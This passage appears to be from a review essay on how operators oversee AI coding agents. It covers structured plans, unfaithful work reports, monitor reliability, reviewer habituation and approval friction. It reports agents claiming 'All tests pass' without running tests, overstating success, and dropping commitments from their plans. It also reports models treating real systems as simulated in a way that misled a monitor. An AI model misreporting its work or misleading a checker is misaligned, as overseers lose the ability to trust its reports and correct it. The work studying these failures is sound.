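| Runs that broke an existing test | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Runs that passed type checking | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Average time per run | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Average cost per run | $4.15 | $3.29 |

If the commitments were independent, a gap as large as the one in the first row would occur by chance only about six times in 1,000. But all 51 commitments came from 13 people, and one careless run can break several at once. The two groups of commitments also differed in content, so the researchers report the counts without a significance test.

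Six of the seven commitments that agents broke under plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments. One participant had asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement in the ticket. The agent never did this, and the comparison appears in the session's log only where the agent repeated the plan. Waypoint's instructions for carrying out a plan tell the agent to run each check and record the result. The difference may therefore come more from those instructions than from the labelled assumptions and decisions.

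The seventh concerned the structure of the code. A participant didn't want the agent to change 83 places in the program one by one, so the plan introduced a data layer, a single module through which the rest of the program would reach the bookmarks. The agent built the module but connected only one of those places to it. It wrote the rule for hiding deleted bookmarks separately into the others, across 34 files. The site can still work correctly, but a developer who later changes the rule has to find every copy.

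Both commitments that agents broke under Waypoint also concerned the software itself. In one case, the participant wanted the server to set a list's sort order, and the plan explicitly ruled out setting it with code that runs after the page loads, but the agent did it that way. In the other, the agent built the server's part of a restore feature but not the interface. Waypoint's better score therefore comes from tests and checks that agents ran, and there is no sign that agents followed instructions about the code more faithfully.

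Prose plans and structured state views both only give the agent text to follow. Liu and colleagues describe plans as advice that nothing enforces, and suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up in the model's input. In their bug-fixing experiments, agents complied with the plan 13% less on a harder set of bugs, and regular reminders reduced violations. No operator had approved the plan in these experiments.

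Departing from a plan isn't always a fault. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, the software's logs of their actions and their final reports in real coding sessions. Across 2,646 sessions with a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan. Many of the dropped steps had probably become unnecessary. This is a reason to keep the operator's commitments separate from the agent's list of edits, so that the agent can depart from that list but has to ask before it drops a commitment.

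### Items marked as met when they are not

The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 acceptance criteria. The agents could check 161 of these themselves, and they marked all 161 as complete and attached evidence to each. They left the other 49 for a person to check. The 161 could all be complete, since an agent can keep working until a check passes. But Felder and colleagues don't report checking the evidence independently, and the participants never saw it.

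Reports from everyday work are less reassuring. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given to developers. One researcher compared each report with the records of the work, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was lacking. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%, and three or more in 57.

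The researchers also classified the mistakes in 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. In many of those cases, the agent had done real work and the tests had passed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. The bookmark plan could fail in the same way if the agent changes the database correctly but search keeps using something else.

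Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 disputes between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.6% of the disputes. In more than a quarter of those cases, or about 1,000, the agent said it had met a developer's condition when visible evidence showed otherwise.

Inaccurate reports also made up a growing share of disputes between February 2025 and April 2026. Disputes as a whole became rarer, so the growing share doesn't mean that inaccurate reports became more common. The increase was not statistically significant within either code editors or terminal sessions alone. More importantly, these figures include only the inaccurate reports that a developer noticed and objected to.

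A final report also leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report four claims, and that reports referred to about one action in 11 on average. A report listing all 59 actions would be too long to be useful, so the low share matters less than which claims the agent makes. In one report the agent wrote "All tests pass", but according to the log it had only run text searches through the test files and had never run the tests.

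The researchers also tested whether reports drift back towards the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it and edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three reported steps match the plan in order, but only two match the log. The score is the share of reported steps that match the plan minus the share that match the log, which here is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means the report matches the plan more closely than the log.

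The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents strayed further from their plans. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score can't be positive. The strength of the trend is therefore hard to interpret. Still, 39% of the 2,327 scored sessions had a positive score, which is a good reason to compare a report with the log when an agent has changed course.

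All three studies draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, so they partly describe the same agents and projects. Experiments with known outcomes support the same conclusion, though the rates vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated tasks in which software could check whether the agent had succeeded. The agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures in settings where only it could act, but in only 3% of its failures in a telecom setting where the user could act too.

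### Assumptions that never reach the list

Even when the agent is required to list its assumptions, a reader can't tell from the list whether it is complete. The agent could list five true, well-supported assumptions about the bookmark site and omit the one about search, and nothing in the list would reveal the omission. Waypoint's extraction pass doesn't guarantee a complete list either, because the agent is rereading its own draft. In the Microsoft study, people prepared the lists by hand, so the study didn't test this extraction step.

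Whether an agent states its assumptions depends partly on the model. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, except for some smaller versions. Qwen and Google's models more often made assumptions without saying so. A traveller who depends on public transport might therefore book a room before discovering that the agent's plan requires a car.

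Another model did the sorting, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 84% of test cases. The results show which models usually mention assumptions, but not whether any model mentions all of its assumptions. Asking a model about its habits is also a poor substitute for watching it, because the models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 traits measured.

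An agent can also support every sentence in its answer and still answer the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, took detailed research questions and removed the kinds of detail that real users had left out of their first attempts. For example, a question about a drug's side effects in children might reach the agent without the words "in children". Three research agents then searched the literature and wrote long answers, which another model scored against the original question.

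The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the text did not fall significantly. The agents often did not notice missing information, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. *AM-Bench* (2026) also reports that agents seldom asked for clarification when the limits on a task were unclear.

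An operator who checked the citations in such an answer would find them sound, but would not find the agent's doubtful assumption that the question was about adults.

### A premise that the agent stated and the evidence contradicted

An assumption can be false even if the agent states it repeatedly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. The assessment closely examines how a model held on to a premise, although it is not about plans or interfaces.

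In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs that the systems were real, but it discounted them while it worked.

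A list of assumptions would probably have included this premise, and the entry would have looked well founded because the people running the exercise had supplied it. The reader needed the evidence against it. Waypoint prompts the agent to state what supports an assumption and what would happen if it were false, but not what evidence the agent has seen against it.

The model's statements were also weak evidence of what it believed. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It now regrets basing such strong claims on what the models said they believed. When researchers paused a copy of the incident and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% when they told it the answer was a private note that the operators would not read.

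In these exercises, people had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The case shows that an agent can state a premise openly, keep seeing signs that the premise is wrong, and never flag it as doubtful, but not how often coding agents ignore evidence against their assumptions.

### Attaching evidence to each item

One remedy is to attach the relevant part of the log, code or test result to each of the agent's claims. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unverified. In one of their cases, a coding tool's plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. They suggest reporting the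 successful test and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose treating claims about actions differently from claims about outcomes. Software can link "I edited the search code" to the edit. A claim such as "search works" needs a link to the action that tested it, and the display could warn the operator if the log contains no such action. That warning would have exposed the agent that reported passing tests without running any.

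An agent can cite real evidence that is about something else. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but it was the previous version that had passed the health check. A link to that check would have helped only a reader who compared the version numbers. Neither group of researchers tested whether better reports change what operators accept.

### Checks by something other than the agent

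A check is more convincing when the agent being checked doesn't perform it. Separate tests can provide such a check, but they cover only what their author thought of. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* sometimes treated test results as guarantees that code was correct. That assumption would have misled them about the run that omitted the website and the mobile app, even though the researchers had written its tests independently.

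A second model can compare the agent's claims with the log. Yang and colleagues built one such checker, FaithDetector, with GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had examined by hand. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found only 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. FaithDetector's detailed instructions evidently helped because they told it to look for particular kinds of mistakes, such as a result that belongs to a different version.

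Other model-based checkers did much worse. No combination of model and prompt that Advani tried scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the checkers tended to accept a confident closing message. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model judge 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 37 that a person rejected and rejected only seven that a person accepted. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated.

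The agent's own explanation can therefore lead the checker to make the same mistake. A checker should at least look for evidence before it reads that explanation, as the separate copies of Claude did when they saw each piece of evidence alone. Even a good checker that does this is comparing claims with records, so it has no claim to test if the agent never mentioned search and never opened the search code.

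### Showing what the agent did not inspect

Waypoint has the agent list the sources it inspected and those it couldn't reach. Software could build much of that list from the log, which records each file the agent opened whether or not the agent mentions it. The software could show, beside the bookmark plan, that the agent had never opened the search code. The operator would then have a reason to ask about search, even if the agent had listed no assumption about it.

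The same log could show which planned steps have no matching action, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest. That would have revealed that the website and mobile changes were missing and that the agent never did the final comparison with the ticket. It would help less with the data layer, because the agent did create the module, and only someone who looked at the code would see that almost nothing used it.

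An agent working on a large program rightly ignores most of it, so a long list of unopened files would be useless. The software would have to pick out the parts that the change might affect, perhaps with a map like Vibe-GUIDE's, and the map could be wrong. The agent may also have opened a file without understanding it. A log of the project's files wouldn't include a restriction recorded somewhere else.

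## Whether operators keep reading, and what it costs them

An accurate record is useful only if the operator reads it. Almost all the experiments with structured displays lasted a session or two, when the display was new and participants knew they were in a study. Operators have less time in everyday work. Waypoint's users spent about ten minutes longer on each plan than people using plan mode, so an operator who approves five plans a day would need roughly 49 extra minutes. The practitioners who admitted in the Waypoint interviews that they skimmed plans would be unlikely to spend that much more time on them.

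### How developers oversee agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and found four kinds of oversight.

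Developers' oversight began before they gave the agent a task, when they changed its settings and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. While the agent worked, they could follow its log and stop it. Afterwards they reviewed the result, and they discussed this kind of oversight most.

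Most participants never chose to look at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. Participants noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant, having found that an agent didn't recover when corrected midway, stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The researchers suspect there was little to monitor because the tasks were small and quick. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so operators have more reason to check on them but also more to read.

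When reviewing the finished work, five participants treated the plan as a "faithful proxy," in the researchers' words, for what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan." This saves time because a plan is much shorter than the code, but it works only if the agent followed the plan. In the Waypoint experiment, agents working from ordinary plans broke seven of the 18 commitments that the researchers traced. A structured plan could make the habit worse, because a tidy list of decisions is an even more convenient substitute for the code.

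Reviewing the code also takes a lot of work. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed something else.

### Too much reasoning to read

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how software practitioners respond when an agent asks for permission to act. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. They found participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so the survey's percentages may not hold for developers in general.

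In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". About a third had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Nearly half believed they read the requests carefully.

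Yet 58% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done. This is reasonable, because people can search a log after something goes wrong without having read it every day. So the number of people who want a log is a poor guide to how many will read it before they approve anything.

People may also not notice when they stop paying attention. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having reduced their oversight but might not notice it as it happened. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people programmed with an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that people felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. On the bookmark site, deleting a bookmark and then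 searching for it would be more informative than running the full test suite, which is a generic check.

Similarly, ten participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* admitted to checking generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done."

### What changed over seven months of reviews

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), cited by Felder and colleagues, looked for declining attention in records of real work. It examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025 and came from public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

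The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the first half with the second. The share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so. The change is larger between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews:

| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
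| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, but reviewers may also have been responding to better code. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The typical size of the pull requests hardly changed. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Neither finding rules out an improvement in the agents' code.

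Approval also correlated more closely with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date, which is some evidence against that explanation. But experience and the date rise together for each reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because someone who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments however carefully they read. The study shows that people object less as they gain experience with agents, but not how many of the missing objections they should have made.

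This matters for structured views because a pull request is already one. It separates changes by file, marks added and removed lines, lets reviewers comment on them, and ends with a formal verdict. Waypoint brings several of these features to plans. If reviewers can get used to pull requests, they can presumably get used to lists of assumptions too. After a hundred true entries, the next one will probably look true as well. Waypoint would also make the decline hard to see, since it treats an entry that nobody rejects as accepted.

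A pull request doesn't label the agent's assumptions, however, and labels might slow the decline. Felder and colleagues suggest studying developers over a longer period in their own projects, which would help settle this.

### Who writes the reasons and who reads them

Designers had trouble recording their reasons long before they had AI agents. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, which divide a discussion into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman's gIBIS (1988) let design teams build these discussions on screen as a network of linked items. For the bookmark site, the issue might be how long to keep deleted bookmarks. The positions would be 14 and 30 days, and the arguments would concern privacy and people who change their minds.

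Architecture decision records, the short files that Takeuchi kept for the subscription app, take less effort. But without an agent, someone still has to interrupt their work to write them.

Grudin blamed this kind of extra work for the failure of shared tools. In one of his examples, from 1988, automatic meeting scheduling benefits the manager who calls the meetings, but everyone else has to keep an electronic calendar up to date. The imbalance is worse for the design records that Felder and colleagues discuss, because the person who benefits may be a colleague who joins a year later.

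An agent spares people the effort of writing records, but that effort also limited how many there were to read, because people recorded only what seemed worth the trouble. Writing down a reason also makes people think it through, whereas an operator reading an agent's records has to judge reasoning they didn't do. Grudin's imbalance can return in a new form if the operator spends time today checking entries that will mostly help whoever maintains the program next year.

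A simple calculation shows when reading an entry saves the operator time. Let p be the chance that the entry is wrong, d the chance that the operator would notice, L the time lost if nobody does, and t the time it takes to read. Reading is worthwhile on average if:

p × d × L > t

Suppose an entry takes 30 seconds to read, an operator loses two hours to each missed error, and operators who read the entries notice half of the errors. Reading then saves time overall if more than one entry in 120 is wrong. If the agent improves until only one in 500 is wrong, reading an entry still takes 30 seconds but saves only about seven on average.

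As these invented numbers illustrate, skimming can be a sensible response to a good agent, but it is a mistake to skim everything equally. If an error would permanently erase customers' bookmarks and take 100 hours to fix, reading that entry would save an average of six minutes even at one error in 500.

### Displays on the agent's terms

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents more than the people who oversee them. (Passi also worked on the interview study of 17 developers.) They argue that developers build agents to "surface their own processing on their own terms", so the operator receives reasoning, commands and results in the order and at the speed the agent produces them. Meanwhile the operator has to do their own work, judge each step and foresee what could go wrong. On the bookmark site, the display might list 60 actions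 when the owner only wants to know whether a deleted bookmark will still appear in search.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents makes operators worse at it. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that if companies train agents on the approvals of tired operators, they may reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it happening.

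They would have developers interrupt the operator at important points, group related changes for review, and leave anything that doesn't need judgement to automatic checks. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding sheer output, and would not ask people to approve work they benefit from approving.

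Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs would be enough, but they argue that explanations can create trust the agent hasn't earned, and that no display can help someone who has been approving things for hours. Tiredness is the more serious problem for structured views because it applies however good the display is.

Even in a structured view, the operator sees the work as the agent understood it if the agent decides what counts as an assumption and how to describe it. A display organized around the operator's concerns might start with the owner's questions, such as who can restore a shared bookmark, and show the evidence for each answer. The paper proposes many remedies but tests none of them, though other researchers have tested a few.

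### Showing fewer items

People don't necessarily review more carefully when they have less to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

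One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action | Model filters the actions | Own rules |
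|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already removed anything dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show why. Once the time spent setting rules is included, the time saved compared with approving every action could be due to chance. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

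The model's filter gave almost as much protection as requiring approval for every action, with little more than half as many approval requests. But Yan had fixed the filter's decisions in advance, and they happened to send every unrequested action for approval. An agent that shortens its own list of assumptions might leave out ones the operator needs to see.

Good filters could save operators a lot of review work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Yet to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the work from one and 29.6% from the other.

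### Matching effort to the stakes

Many developers already try to save their attention for risky work. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 70% oversaw agents more closely when a task was important or risky, and about 77% took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. In the earlier interviews, one developer who worked on a larger system approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" when building demonstrations.

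Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, and ask for more confirmation when it can't. A plan could do the same, giving the 14-day limit more prominence than the name of a database column, since users couldn't recover their bookmarks after the deadline.

A warning doesn't guarantee a careful decision. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, even though the task didn't require it.

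The software also has to recognise which actions have serious consequences. Yan tested a separate model that sorted tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. When a simulated user banned one kind of action, the model failed to block 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the model several times, and five of them received different action labels from one run to the next. A coding agent could similarly misjudge the nightly job that empties the Trash.

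None of these studies compares scaling effort to the stakes with spreading the same effort evenly, so they don't show that scaling catches more errors. The main argument for scaling is the effort it takes to read everything.

### Friction before approval

Another approach is to make the operator think before they can approve. Psychologists and designers call such features cognitive forcing functions. The software might prompt the operator to give their own answer before it shows the agent's, or to say what could fail before it shows the test results. The bookmark site's owner might be more likely to think of search if they were asked what could fail before they saw the passing tests.

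Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions with 199 people in 2021. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the friction changed people's behaviour but made the system less pleasant to use and didn't affect everyone equally. The book warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box, and advises against adding the same friction everywhere.

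In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying meeting minutes. Each person saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

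Before giving their final judgement, 45 people had to pick a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own. Another 50 named the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group of 59 did both exercises, and 60 people did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered a changed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who read the plan without doing an exercise. The exercises did not significantly increase mental workload.

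A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results. It puts the odds of a correct judgement 55% lower for people who looked for assumptions than for people who did no exercise. It also reverses which tasks were harder. The most likely explanation is that someone coded right and wrong answers backwards. If so, looking for assumptions significantly reduced mistakes compared with doing no exercise, and the experiment would be good evidence for this kind of friction. Ghosh and colleagues would need to check the coding before anyone could rely on either conclusion.

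Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, although those who used it accepted faulty plans most often. Popularity is therefore a poor way to choose between forms of friction. The experiment lasted only about an hour per person, too short to show whether people would start clicking through the questions.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could check whether an operator is still reading by planting known errors in the agent's output. A missed error would be a sign that the operator needs a break or more training. This test would measure attention more directly than approval rates, which can rise because the agent has improved. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge staff. Someone would also have to remove the planted errors before the agent started work, and an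 operator who found one might stop looking for real ones.
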